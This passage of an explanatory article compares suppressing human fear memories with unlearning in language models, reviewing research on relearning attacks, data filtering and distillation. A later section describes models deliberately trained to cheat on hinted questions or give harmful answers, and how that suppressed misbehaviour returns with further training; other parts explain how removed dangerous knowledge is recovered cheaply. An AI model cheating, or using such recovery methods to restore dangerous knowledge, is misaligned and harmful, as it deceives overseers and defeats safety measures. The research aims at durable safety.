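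Deliberate forgetting can also impair memories unrelated to the target. In a 2016 study, Hulbert, Henson and Anderson gave volunteers reminders of things they had learned and asked them to keep some of those memories out of mind. The volunteers also saw unrelated pictures between the reminders. They later remembered a picture less well if it had appeared shortly before or after they suppressed a memory. The researchers called this an amnesic shadow and proposed that suppressing a memory reduces activity in the hippocampus, which people need to store new experiences.

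Unlearning has no counterpart to this shadow, because a model forms no new memories between training updates. If anything, the retain examples used alongside the forget set are the best protected, because the retain loss acts on them directly.

How far propranolol's effect spreads depends on the reminder. *Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear* describes an experiment in which 32 people learned to fear two coloured squares, both paired with the same shock. The next day, they all took propranolol. An hour later, as a reminder, 17 saw one of the squares and 15 received a half-strength shock. A day after that, those who had seen a square sweated less in response to that square but still reacted to the other. Those who had received the weak shock reacted less to both squares, and the difference was still there two weeks later.

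The toy memory can reproduce this pattern if we delete an answer and not a question. Suppose the squares are two keys and the shock is the answer v1 that both return. We can then remove v1 from everything the matrix produces:

new W = W − v1(v1ᵀW)

Now no key can return v1. In the earlier example, the memory would lose "Ron" both as Harry's friend and as the first name of the film director Ron Howard. The damage depends on which questions share an answer, and no longer on how similar the questions are.

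Whether such a broad effect counts as damage depends on the patient. Rita Magil might have been glad to lose her fear of everything that reminded her of the crash, but some wariness of cars that run red lights is worth keeping. Treating the memory through a single cue is more selective, but a patient with dozens of triggers might need dozens of sessions.

The evidence for the broad effect is promising but limited. That experiment had no placebo group. A later one with 35 people did, and propranolol again reduced the response to both squares. The experimenters knew who had taken the drug. Their analysis of the 32 people also appears to count each person twice, once for each square, which would make the result look more certain than it is. They measured sweating, which propranolol did not affect in other laboratories' experiments.

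The researchers tested the volunteers on only three coloured squares, two that had come with a shock and one that never had. If the treatment had also weakened some unrelated fear, they would not have found out.

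## Whether removed memories and knowledge are gone or only out of reach

Failure to express a memory or a fact is weak evidence that it is gone, so researchers also check whether it comes back with time, in a new setting or after a little new learning.

### How fear returns

*Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* describes three ways fear can return after extinction: with the passage of time (spontaneous recovery), in a new setting (renewal), or after a reminder such as a mild shock (reinstatement).

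*Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an experiment in which Quirk tested groups of rats at different times, up to 14 days after extinction. Although the rats stayed in their home cages until the test, the groups tested later showed more fear. *Enhancement of extinction memory by pharmacological and behavioral interventions* followed rats for up to 28 days, and extinction again suppressed fear only temporarily.

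According to *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, renewal, the return of extinguished fear, can happen both in the place where the animal first learned the fear and in a place it has never seen. The memory of danger carries over to new places more easily than the memory of safety, so a patient who has become calm in a therapist's office may still be afraid at a crossroads. *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning* reports that relapse is frequent.

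Savings, which means faster learning the second time, can reveal a memory that produces no response at all. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured it in the 1880s by learning lists of meaningless syllables, forgetting them and learning them again:

savings = (effort the first time − effort the second time) ÷ effort the first time

Suppose someone once needed 20 readings to learn a poem, can no longer recite a line of it, and now needs only 12 to relearn it. That is 40 percent fewer, so something of the poem must have remained. The rats that lost their way in Przybyslawski and colleagues' maze after propranolol also relearned it quickly. But fast relearning can come from general experience, because a rat that is used to mazes learns any maze faster. A fair test would compare them with rats that have as much experience of mazes but never learned this one.

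Researchers use the return of fear to distinguish blocked reconsolidation from extinction. According to *Interference Conditions of the Reconsolidation Process in Humans*, a time delay, a new setting or a reminder can revive a fear that extinction has suppressed, but not one that failed to reconsolidate. By this standard, the 2009 startle experiment succeeded, because unannounced shocks did not revive the startle response in people who had taken propranolol before the reminder.

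If fear returns, the memory was still there, but if it doesn't, the memory may be gone or the suppression may just be unusually durable. *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories* reports on mice that had feared a sound for 30 days. They explored an unfamiliar open space for five minutes, and two hours later they had a reminder followed by extinction. Their fear did not return with time, in a new setting or after a reminder, but the researchers concluded only that the extinction memory had persisted, which is a much weaker claim than erasure.

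### Bringing back a memory with light

In mice, researchers can activate the engram directly, without a cue. In 2015, Ryan, Roy, Tonegawa and colleagues tagged the brain cells that were active while a mouse learned to fear a box, using a protein that makes a cell fire when light falls on it. Right after the training, they injected anisomycin, the drug that had prevented reconsolidation in Nader's rats. The mice later showed amnesia for the training, but when the researchers switched on the light, the memory came back. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* explains that the dose was moderate, enough to prevent the connections between cells from strengthening but not enough to stop the cells from making the tag.

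Many researchers had thought that the brain stores a memory through that strengthening. The mice had evidently kept something of the memory without it, but seeing the box could not bring it back.

Light has since brought back memories that mice lost in other ways. Mice normally forget what they learn in infancy. *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* describes mice that received shocks at 17 days old and froze when light activated the tagged cells at 63 days. Mice with as many tagged cells but no shocks did not freeze, so the light alone did not cause the freezing. *Restoring access to long-term social recognition memories disrupted by sleep deprivation* reports that one session of light restored mice's memory of another mouse, and that they still recognised it two days later without more light. According to *Optogenetics*, similar results in mice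 with early Alzheimer's-like amnesia suggest that the fault lay in retrieval, not storage. *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* (Gisquet-Verrier, 2022) discusses a broader proposal by Ryan and Frankland that forgetting in general is a weakening of access to engram cells, and that it can be reversed.

More recent work suggests that blocking protein synthesis strongly enough can also prevent light from triggering recall. Kim, Hong and Kaang (2026), in *Comprehensive protein synthesis inhibition impairs natural and artificial memory recall*, gave mice five shocks in a box, then injected some with anisomycin and others with both anisomycin and cycloheximide, which stops cells from making protein at a different step. Both groups remembered the box poorly two days later. Light then made the eight mice given only anisomycin freeze in an unfamiliar box, but it had no significant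 effect on the seven given both drugs. The same laboratory had already found that blocking protein synthesis for six hours abolished recall by light.

Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a single dose of anisomycin stops the connections between engram cells from growing larger but still lets new ones form, and that stimulating the cells with light can trigger recall through these small connections. A fuller blockade may prevent the connections from forming. If that is right, a memory that is out of reach differs physically from one that is gone.

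The experiment doesn't settle whether the memory was gone or only out of reach, because the groups were small and the researchers stimulated only one pathway, from the hippocampus to the amygdala. The tagging method also depends on the cells making new protein, so the two drugs together might have interfered with the tag as well as the memory, leaving fewer cells for the light to act on.

The successes also call for caution because they rely on a tag, added by the researchers, that records which cells were active during learning. Picking out the right cells is part of remembering, and here the light does it for the mouse. The comparison with mice that had no shocks shows that something learned survives beyond those cells, but freezing doesn't show how much of the original experience remains.

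Even so, the results count against the claim that blocking reconsolidation erases a memory. Nader's rats stopped fearing the tone after anisomycin, but Ryan's mice, which failed to react to the box after the same drug, still had a recoverable memory of it. The evidence from Kim and colleagues is less direct, because they gave the drugs after learning and not after recall. But propranolol acts on protein synthesis much less directly than anisomycin, so it would be surprising if a 40-milligram pill destroyed a memory that anisomycin can leave recoverable. Researchers can't tag a person's cells to check whether the memory remains. The safest description of the human result is that propranolol, when it works, stops one response to a memory for as long as researchers have looked.

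### Repairing one fact restores another

A stored model has no equivalent of spontaneous recovery, because its weights do not change with time. The closest equivalent of renewal is when rewording or translating a prompt brings out an answer the model had stopped giving. The closest equivalent of reinstatement is relearning, in which a small amount of further training recovers unlearned knowledge.

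Relearning can happen even if the new training never mentions the target, and the toy memory of the last section shows how. Deleting "Ron" left the question about Sherlock Holmes with a slightly wrong answer, v2 − ρv1. Suppose the developers notice this and train the memory on the Holmes question alone until it returns "Watson" again. Gradient descent then adds back exactly what was missing:

retrained W = new W + ρv1k2ᵀ

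The question about Harry Potter used to return zero after the deletion. Now it returns

(retrained W) k1 = ρv1 × (k2ᵀk1) = ρ²v1

With an overlap of 0.1, the repair restores 1 percent of the deleted answer, and with an overlap of 0.6 it restores 36 percent, even though it never trains the memory on "Ron". Deleting "Ron" also subtracted a faint copy of it from the answer about Watson, and correcting that answer added the copy back to the memory.

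Small overlaps add up here as well. If the developers repair 36 facts whose keys each overlap k1 by 0.1 and are perpendicular to one another, they also restore 36 percent. Even a short restored vector may be enough, because in this memory it points exactly towards "Ron", so a system that picks the nearest name by direction would choose correctly. In a memory with thousands of facts, errors from the others could outweigh a 1 percent trace but probably not a 36 percent one.

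If the developers had used the deletion that protects Watson, training on Holmes would restore nothing, since there would be no error to correct. But that deletion would have done more damage to a third, unprotected fact, which overlaps Harry's by 0.6. Repairing that fact would restore 0.94 × 0.6, or 56 percent, of Ron. A retain loss can therefore protect a model against training on the facts in the retain set while leaving it more vulnerable to training on other facts.

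### A network small enough to read

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of recovery in two-layer networks. In a typical case, the network received 16 true-or-false values in four groups of four, and had to answer yes if all four values in at least one group were true. Each group stood for one piece of knowledge. After training, the researchers could see the groups in the weights, which nobody can do for a fact in a large language model.

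They then used three methods to remove one group. The first was gradient ascent. In the second, a task vector, they trained a copy of the network further on that group and subtracted the resulting change from the original weights. In the third, distillation, they trained a fresh network to imitate the original using examples that left the group out. With the first two methods, the altered network never detected the removed group but still detected the others.

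Finally, Kodama and colleagues trained each network for up to 60 epochs, or passes through the data, and recorded when it first detected the erased group 80 percent of the time. The table gives the median number of epochs for the runs that reached 80 percent.

| How the group was removed | Training on the erased group | Training on all groups | Training on the other groups only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
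| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% of runs never recovered) |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% never recovered) |
| Distillation | 17 | No run recovered | No run recovered |

Of the networks compared here, the distilled one is closest to a network that never learned the group. It needed 17 epochs, while the network that had undergone gradient ascent needed 7, a savings of 59 percent. Part of this difference may arise because the distilled network was a poor learner. It failed to learn the missing group even from data that included it, perhaps because the other groups had already taken up its neurons. But its poor learning can't explain why the other two kinds of network recovered a group that was absent from the new data.

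The reason is fairly clear from the weights. Gradient ascent and the task vector barely changed the weights' direction, with a cosine distance from the original of at most 0.02, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated. After distillation, the distance was about 1. The first two methods had changed the network just enough to stop it from detecting the group, and had left the structure that encoded the group in place.

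Further training could have undone such a small change by accident. To check, Kodama and colleagues measured how much of the later movement lay along the line of the original erasure. For groups of four to eight values, random movement would have about 0.3 to 0.4 of its length along that line. The measured averages were between 0.91 and 1 after erasure with a task vector, and between 0.71 and 1 after erasure with gradient ascent. The measure is the same whether the weights moved forwards or backwards along the line, but they presumably moved backwards, since the erased group came back.

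When the groups shared some of their values, recovery from the other groups was easier, as the toy memory predicts. The median recovery time after gradient ascent fell from 37 to 25 epochs, and the share of runs that never recovered fell from 54 to 17 percent. These networks are so small that the results are weak evidence about language models, but they show that the mechanism is not limited to one matrix.

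### Sentence form as a reminder

In a language model it is less obvious which facts overlap. Sharing a topic seems to matter less than an earlier benchmark, BLUR, suggested. In BLUR, training on text about a topic seemed to bring back more of the removed facts about it, as if learning Harry Potter's birthday could also restore who his friends are. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, point out that BLUR's on-topic training sets were larger, so the model also took more training steps on them. When they gave every set the same number of steps and counted the best result, most of the advantage of on-topic text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even the meaningless filler text "Lorem ipsum" brought back about as much as text about Harry.

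They suspected that sentence form mattered more, and tested this with the invented authors of TOFU. A model unlearned ten authors, and the researchers checked whether it could still name them when asked, for example, for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. They then trained it further on one of two sets:

- questions about the same authors in other forms, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born
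- questions in the same form about other authors, such as the full name of the author born in Taipei

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same authors restored none of the names, even though the training text contained them. Training on questions of the same form restored names after a few updates. Questions of the same form also worked better than training on the same authors after the other unlearning methods, and after SCRUB they restored the names completely.

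Yoon and colleagues explain this by separating each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the keyword that completes it. All the target answers share the template, so every unlearning step makes it less likely, while each name appears only a few times. The loss rose faster on the template than on the name. The model had mostly lost its tendency to begin answers with the template, and a few questions about a writer from Taipei were enough to restore it.

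As a remedy, the researchers had GPT-4o reword the forget questions in many forms before unlearning, so the model couldn't reduce its loss just by forgetting one template. After 50 unlearning steps, the names no longer came back. The model also needed fewer steps to forget, and its average score on the authors it was meant to keep rose from 0.16 to 0.31. But TOFU's questions are far more uniform than ordinary writing, so sentence form probably matters less for knowledge a model learned from novels and web pages.

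Sentence form works somewhat like the setting in renewal. In extinction, a rat learns that the tone is safe in a particular box, and in unlearning, a model can learn not to answer questions with a particular sentence form. In both cases the suppression is tied to something incidental. Rewording the forget set would then correspond to carrying out exposure therapy in several places. But fear can return in a new room without further training, whereas Yoon and colleagues had to change their model's weights to bring the answers back. Their result is more like reinstatement, in which a few shocks without the cue revive the fear of the cue. However, shared form plays little part in reinstatement, where the shocks and the old memory have the unpleasant event in common.

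### More durable unlearning

If unlearning leaves knowledge in place, there ought to be signs of it among the neurons. Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for them in a model with three billion weights that had unlearned facts about celebrities, such as which country someone comes from. They estimated how much each neuron raised or lowered the probability of the old answer:

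influence = the neuron's value × the effect of a small increase in that value on the answer's probability

Unlearning that removes knowledge should weaken the neurons that support the answer. The usual methods mainly caused other neurons to suppress it. Later training on 1,000 harmless instruction-following examples brought back 14 to 33 percent of the forgotten answers about celebrities, though none of the examples concerned those celebrities.

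Yang and colleagues added a penalty that stops this opposition from growing, so that the model can forget only by weakening the support. After training on a tenth of the forgotten facts, the model recovered 15 percent of the rest with the penalty and 48 percent without it. After the harmless training, it recovered 13 percent with the penalty and 33 percent without it. The advantage over negative preference optimization was smaller, since the model recovered 18 and 19 percent with that method. Percentages such as 4.76, which is one in 21, suggest that the tests used few facts, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

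Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, trace the fragility to the directions in which unlearning moves the internal state. When a model reads many texts, its internal state varies a great deal along a few directions and very little along thousands of others. Unlearning mostly changes the state along the few busy directions, and later training reverses those changes first. Their approximation for one direction is

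share recovered = 1 − exp(−c × variance × training steps)

where c is a positive constant. Take a busy direction with 100 times the variance of a quiet one. By the time training has reversed 90 percent of the change along the busy direction, it has reversed about 2 percent along the quiet one. Xiao and colleagues therefore take the busy directions out before computing the forget loss. On its own this made only a modest difference to recovery. It helped considerably more in combination with an existing technique that filters the training updates in a similar way, though some knowledge still came back.

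To measure recovery, they used a test by Deeb and Roger that distinguishes recovered knowledge from newly learned knowledge. In one version, researchers make the model unlearn the dates of twentieth-century events, retrain it on 80 percent of them and test it on the other 20 percent. Learning when the Berlin Wall fell doesn't teach the model when the *Titanic* sank, so if it then gives the second date correctly, that date must still have been in the weights. According to Xiao and colleagues, earlier unlearning methods had recovery rates above 88 percent on tests like this.

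An unlearned model that resists adversarial prompts may not resist further training. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) aims for an even spread of probability on the forget set, as Yuan and colleagues preferred, but stops training on a token once the model is uncertain enough about it. The resulting model held up well against reworded questions, two kinds of manipulative prompt, and strings of characters found by automated search to draw out the answer. But one pass of training on the forget set cut its overall score on TOFU by 69 percent on average.

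### Whether suppressed behaviours return

Developers also want to remove behaviours, and these can come back too. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with models deliberately trained to misbehave. Some cheated on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a senior researcher had chosen it. Others had learned to write insecure code and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment.

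They then suppressed the behaviour in several ways. Plain fine-tuning trains the model on good answers. Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones. Their own method, PEARL, extends reinforcement learning by starting some answers partway through an example of the bad behaviour and rewarding the model for returning to good behaviour. A model trained only on answers that begin well may be unable to recover once an answer has begun badly.

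The table shows that before suppression, the larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, switched from a right answer to the hinted wrong one 70 percent of the time.

| Method | Right after suppression | After 2,000 examples of cheating | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

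In all three cases, suppression appeared successful when tested right afterward, but further training on reasoning problems unrelated to hints roughly doubled the cheating.

PEARL's advantage was clearest for harmful answers. After training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code, the share of harmful answers rose from 4 to 15 percent with plain fine-tuning but stayed below 2 percent with PEARL. Further training on unrelated reasoning data barely changed the share. The same AI judge rewarded answers during training and scored them afterwards, which might have made PEARL look better than it was, though He and colleagues also checked the results with other judges.

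PEARL's lead did not hold on the smaller Qwen3-4B. There, PEARL and plain fine-tuning were equally durable against 500 examples of cheating, and plain fine-tuning held up better against 2,000. He and colleagues suggest that plain fine-tuning can work well when the trigger is known, because developers can then train against it directly. Gradient ascent produced the lowest cheating rate on the small model, 0.6 percent, but it did so by breaking the model, which also got fewer than 1 percent of the hinted questions right.

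The cheating model gives a rough check for savings. The original training used 2,000 examples and raised cheating from 26 to 70 percent. After suppression, another 2,000 examples raised it to 36 percent at most. If the two rounds of training were otherwise comparable, the models relearned more slowly than they had learned, which is the opposite of savings. Training on good answers seems to have left some resistance, as extinction does. The old habit may still remain, since the same weights can hold both.

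### A comparison with a model that never learned

Researchers in both fields have mistaken a failure to retrieve information for its erasure. Eldan and Russinovich judged from their model's answers that they had effectively removed its knowledge of Harry Potter, and amnesia after anisomycin long seemed to mean that the brain had failed to store the memory. Researchers later reached seemingly lost information in the brain by activating neurons with light, and in language models with a little further training.

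With models, researchers can also use a retrained model as a control. The 69 percent fall in BLADE's score can't by itself show that knowledge had survived, since any model would learn something about the authors from being trained on them. The useful quantity is the difference:

leftover knowledge ≈ recovery of the unlearned model − recovery of a retrained model given the same training

This is the savings effect Ebbinghaus measured, but with a proper control. The mice that had tagged cells but received no shocks were a similar control in the infant memory experiment.

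Comparison with a retrained model also shows when unlearning has gone too far. On the smallest TOFU task, a model trained without the two target authors still gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.17, because some answers are easy to guess. BLADE lowered this to 0.002, and its model sometimes answered questions about those authors with meaningless characters. Yet BLADE got 0.81 on the test's combined score and the retrained model got 0.66, so a method that removed too much scored higher than the model used as the standard for correct unlearning. An outsider who got gibberish only when asking about a particular person could also guess that someone had requested the removal of information about that person.

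Inspecting the weights directly is less conclusive. Kodama and colleagues could do this because they knew what each group looked like in a two-layer network. In a large model, nobody can yet identify all the stored information about an author. A small distance from the original weights suggests that the change was shallow, but a large distance doesn't show that the information is gone, because even two retrained models differ in their weights. For now, better evidence comes from training the unlearned model and a retrained one on the same harmless text and checking whether only the unlearned model starts to recover the removed information.

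## Preventing a memory from forming instead of removing it later

Unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it, and propranolol given when a memory is recalled may only weaken it, so it might be better to act earlier. For example, doctors have tried giving propranolol in the hours after a trauma, while the memory is still consolidating, and developers can leave the unwanted text out of training.

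### Propranolol in the first hours

Stress hormones strengthen the memory of whatever is happening, so a beta blocker might leave a trauma memory no stronger than an ordinary one. *Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma* cites experiments in which healthy volunteers took propranolol before a distressing story. They later recalled less of its stressful content, but their general memory of the story was normal.

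People can't take propranolol before an unexpected accident, so participants in four trials took it afterwards. The table uses the doses and counts from *Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

| Trial | People | First dose | Daily dose of propranolol | People with PTSD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pitman (2002) | 41 | Within 6 hours | 160 mg for 10 days, then a taper | At one month, 1 of 10 on propranolol and 6 of 20 on placebo |
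| Vaiva (2003) | 19 | Within 2 to 20 hours | 120 mg for 7 days, then a taper | At two months, 1 of 11 on propranolol and 3 of 8 on no drug |
| Stein (2007) | 48 | Within 48 hours | Up to 120 mg, over 14 days | No preventive effect |
| Hoge (2012) | 34 | Within 12 hours | 240 mg, over 19 days | No preventive effect |

The first two results look promising but come from very few people. If propranolol did nothing, about 23 percent of trials like Pitman's would still favour it by at least as much. In that trial, the gap had almost closed by three months, with PTSD in about 10 percent of the propranolol group and 13 percent of the placebo group. But patients who had taken the drug had weaker physical reactions when they imagined the event, as in Brunet's first trial with recall. Vaiva's trial had no placebo, so the patients knew whether they were being treated.

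*Prevention of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder After Trauma* reports that the two later controlled trials found no preventive effect. Li and colleagues view Stein's trial more favourably because symptom scores in the propranolol group fell over eight months, but that fall is weak evidence of a benefit unless the placebo group improved less. In Hoge's trial, patients who took their pills reliably had weaker bodily reactions than the placebo group at five weeks. The researchers picked out those patients after the trial, which makes a chance finding more likely. The dose in that trial is also unclear, because Li and colleagues give 240 milligrams a day in one place and doses of 40 and 60 milligrams in another.

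### Why it did not become standard care

The trials were too small to settle the question. *Pharmacological prevention and early treatment of post-traumatic stress disorder* puts the rate of PTSD in high-risk groups at about 15 percent. If propranolol could lower that to 10 percent, a worthwhile benefit, a trial would need nearly 700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. The four trials had about 140 people between them, and 14 of those took gabapentin, a different drug. Recruiting more would be hard, since Stein's team screened 5,062 people to enrol 48.

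Even with that benefit, doctors would have to treat 20 people to prevent one case of PTSD, and most of the 20 would have been fine without the drug. It can also cause harm. Two of Vaiva's patients stopped taking it abruptly, and one of them had severe anxiety.

Other treatments also have better evidence. Astill Wright and colleagues found that propranolol failed when patients took it within 12 hours of a trauma, whereas hydrocortisone reduced the number who developed PTSD. Hydrocortisone is a medical form of cortisol, a stress hormone, so the idea that less stress hormone means a less harmful memory is too simple. There is also evidence that trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy helps people who already have acute symptoms.

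The failure has several possible explanations. Astill Wright and colleagues suggest that consolidation may last only six hours, or that patients may need to recall the event while the drug is active. Adrenaline may also have had most of its effect by the time a patient reaches hospital. These explanations are hard to test because nobody can measure how far consolidation has progressed in an emergency department patient.

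Because the patient has already been in the crash, even a successful drug could at most change how the brain stores it, which is not prevention in the developer's sense. Developers can leave a text out of a model's training. For Rita Magil, the equivalent would have been taking another road that day and avoiding the crash.

### Leaving the text out

Prevention matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several such models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, some with and some without text about potentially dangerous biology. They flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a keyword list, then used a small trained classifier to choose which flagged documents to drop. A stricter version of the filter dropped every flagged document, about 8 percent of the total.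 Even the version that required the most computation added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training.

On multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology, the strictly filtered model got 35 percent right, compared with 43 percent for the unfiltered one. When the researchers scored each answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered model got 24 percent, about the level of guessing, and the unfiltered one got 36 percent. Filtering also lowered the MMLU score from 44.9 to 43.2 percent. Using the classifier in the last phase of training kept the MMLU score at 44.8 percent and still removed most of the dangerous knowledge.

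Unlike many unlearned models, the models trained on filtered data did not regain the knowledge when O'Brien and colleagues trained them on harmless Wikipedia text. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens about the removed subject, whereas defences added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

Someone who has the right text can still overcome that resistance cheaply. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing. Collecting the text could cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble.

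Filtering also removes harmless documents by mistake. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were hazardous. A less strict filter removes less harmless text but misses more hazardous text.

Rathi and Radford (2026) reduce this problem in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* by filtering tokens instead of whole documents. They point out that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some French from phrases quoted in those documents. A document filter would have to discard an entire English article to remove one French phrase.

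They tested the method on medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents was less effective, equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of about 30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and slightly lower in biology, but kept its scores in other subjects.

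### Steering a topic into weights that can be deleted

Selective gradient masking keeps the unwanted text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it. Wybitul and colleagues used it to vary entanglement, but Shilov and colleagues designed it for removal. They reserved a small part of each layer for biology, one of its 32 attention heads and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units. When the model trained on text labelled as biology, each weight changed by

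change = −(step size × gradient × mask)

The mask was 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for the others, so only the reserved weights learned. For a sample of text labelled as something else, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. They trained the whole model normally on the remaining text. At the end, they set the reserved weights to zero.

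Mislabelled text does less harm with this method than with filtering, where the model learns from everything the filter misses. Once the reserved weights are good at predicting biology, an unlabelled biology article mainly changes those weights, so deleting them removes most of what the model learned from it. Shilov and colleagues measured this by removing Spanish from a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7 percent of the unlabelled text.

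For biology, they trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia. It lost more biology knowledge than filtered models with equal general ability, but needed about 5 percent more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general ability. These models were too small to test with exams on dangerous subjects, so the evidence is how well they predict text. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends this work to models with up to 5 billion parameters, and Maiwald and colleagues report that removal had a larger effect in its larger models.

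### How much relearning it takes

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent in *DETER*. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents they had removed. Gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, but here it barely affected general ability, perhaps because the ordinary steps in between repaired the damage.

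The table shows how many tokens about the removed subject each altered model needed before it predicted that subject as well as an unfiltered model.

| Method | Biology, 254 million parameters (Shilov and colleagues) | Medicine, about 1 billion parameters (Glarou and Jaggi) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU after training | 13 million | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
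| Filtering tokens | Not tested | 0.23 million |
| Gradient masking | 92 million | Not tested |
| Filtering documents, with gradient ascent during training | Not tested | 2.09 million |

The figures can't be compared across the two columns. Glarou and Jaggi chose the learning rate and schedule that restored each model fastest, and they applied RMU to a model they had already filtered. A model may also get better at predicting medical articles by picking up their style before it learns much medicine. *Deep Ignorance* tested answers to questions instead, which may be one reason its filtered models resisted retraining for so much longer.

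The size of filtering's advantage over unlearning is uncertain. Shilov and colleagues found that filtering took about seven times as much relearning to undo as RMU. Rathi and Radford found a factor of only 1.5 for filtering documents and 13 for removing tokens. Gradient masking may also resist relearning partly because the masked model is slightly weaker. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a loosely filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match its general ability, and the two relearned at similar rates in the later stages.

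Still, active suppression during training produced the largest gain in the *DETER* experiments, making relearning 20 times slower than filtering alone did. O'Brien and colleagues tried another active approach, training models on false statements about dangerous biology, and found no convincing benefit over filtering. Even the strongest *DETER* model relearned the material after about 2 million tokens, roughly the length of 15 novels.

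A model whose earlier training data was perfectly filtered learns the subject for the first time during this training. The earlier filtering can't prevent that, just as avoiding one crash doesn't protect a person from later ones.

### Training a fresh model on an unlearned one

A developer who has already trained a model may not want to start again with filtered data. Distillation lets them reuse that model. They first apply an unlearning method to it for the target knowledge, then train a new model, the student, to imitate the unlearned model's output probabilities.

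Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show why the student should start from random weights. They trained one model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students matched the English-only model's outputs almost perfectly, but the first relearned Korean quickly, while the second was about as slow as the English-only model. A model can therefore behave almost exactly like one that never learned something and still have the knowledge in its weights.

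The toy memory from the earlier sections would not benefit from distillation. It has only one matrix, so a student that matched all its answers would end up with the same matrix, including the faint trace of "Ron". A large network can produce the same answers with many different sets of weights, so a fresh student can copy the behaviour without copying whatever the old weights still hold. The student would still copy any collateral damage that affects the teacher's answers.

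To save computing, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model instead of replacing it:

student's starting weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

The student keeps all the old weights at α = 0 and none at α = 1. The constant β sets the strength of the noise. Higher values of α made relearning slower, but the damage took more training to repair. At its strongest setting, the method produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and it used 60 to 80 percent as much computing as the retraining. It also needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the training data.

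Those results come from small models that had learned Korean or arithmetic. On Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, the method slowed the relearning of dangerous knowledge but lowered the average MMLU score by 4.88 percent. Lee and colleagues attribute the drop to too little distillation, which used only 0.015 percent as much text as the original training. That is plausible, but they did not test it with a full distillation run. Developers who already distil large models into cheaper ones could add an unlearning step beforehand at little extra cost.

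### Knowledge that comes in another way

A model may infer part of a missing subject from data on other subjects. Maiwald and colleagues tested this with protein language models, which predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words. They removed all viral proteins and their close relatives from the training data, then trained the filtered model further on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. This closed 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered model in predicting the effects of viral mutations, and 33 percent on a separate set of viral tests. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so it stayed ahead. Training the filtered model on the viral proteins themselves restored the lost ability for at most about $80 of computing.

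A user can also supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given each paper's abstract. Circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal state on harmful text, prevented this, but no defence worked when the researchers also trained the model on the removed subject. Shilov and colleagues expect gradient masking to have the same weakness. Reading about a crash is very different for a person from having been in one, but a model may be able to explain a dangerous procedure after only reading the instructions.

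### What developers do

In early 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading developers use basic data filtering as part of their safety work, citing documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Developers who keep their weights private can also run classifiers that check users' prompts and the model's answers, though users still find ways around them. Data filtering is also common among biological models. Maiwald and colleagues report that the makers of Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells, and that ESM3-open was trained without a large set of viral proteins.

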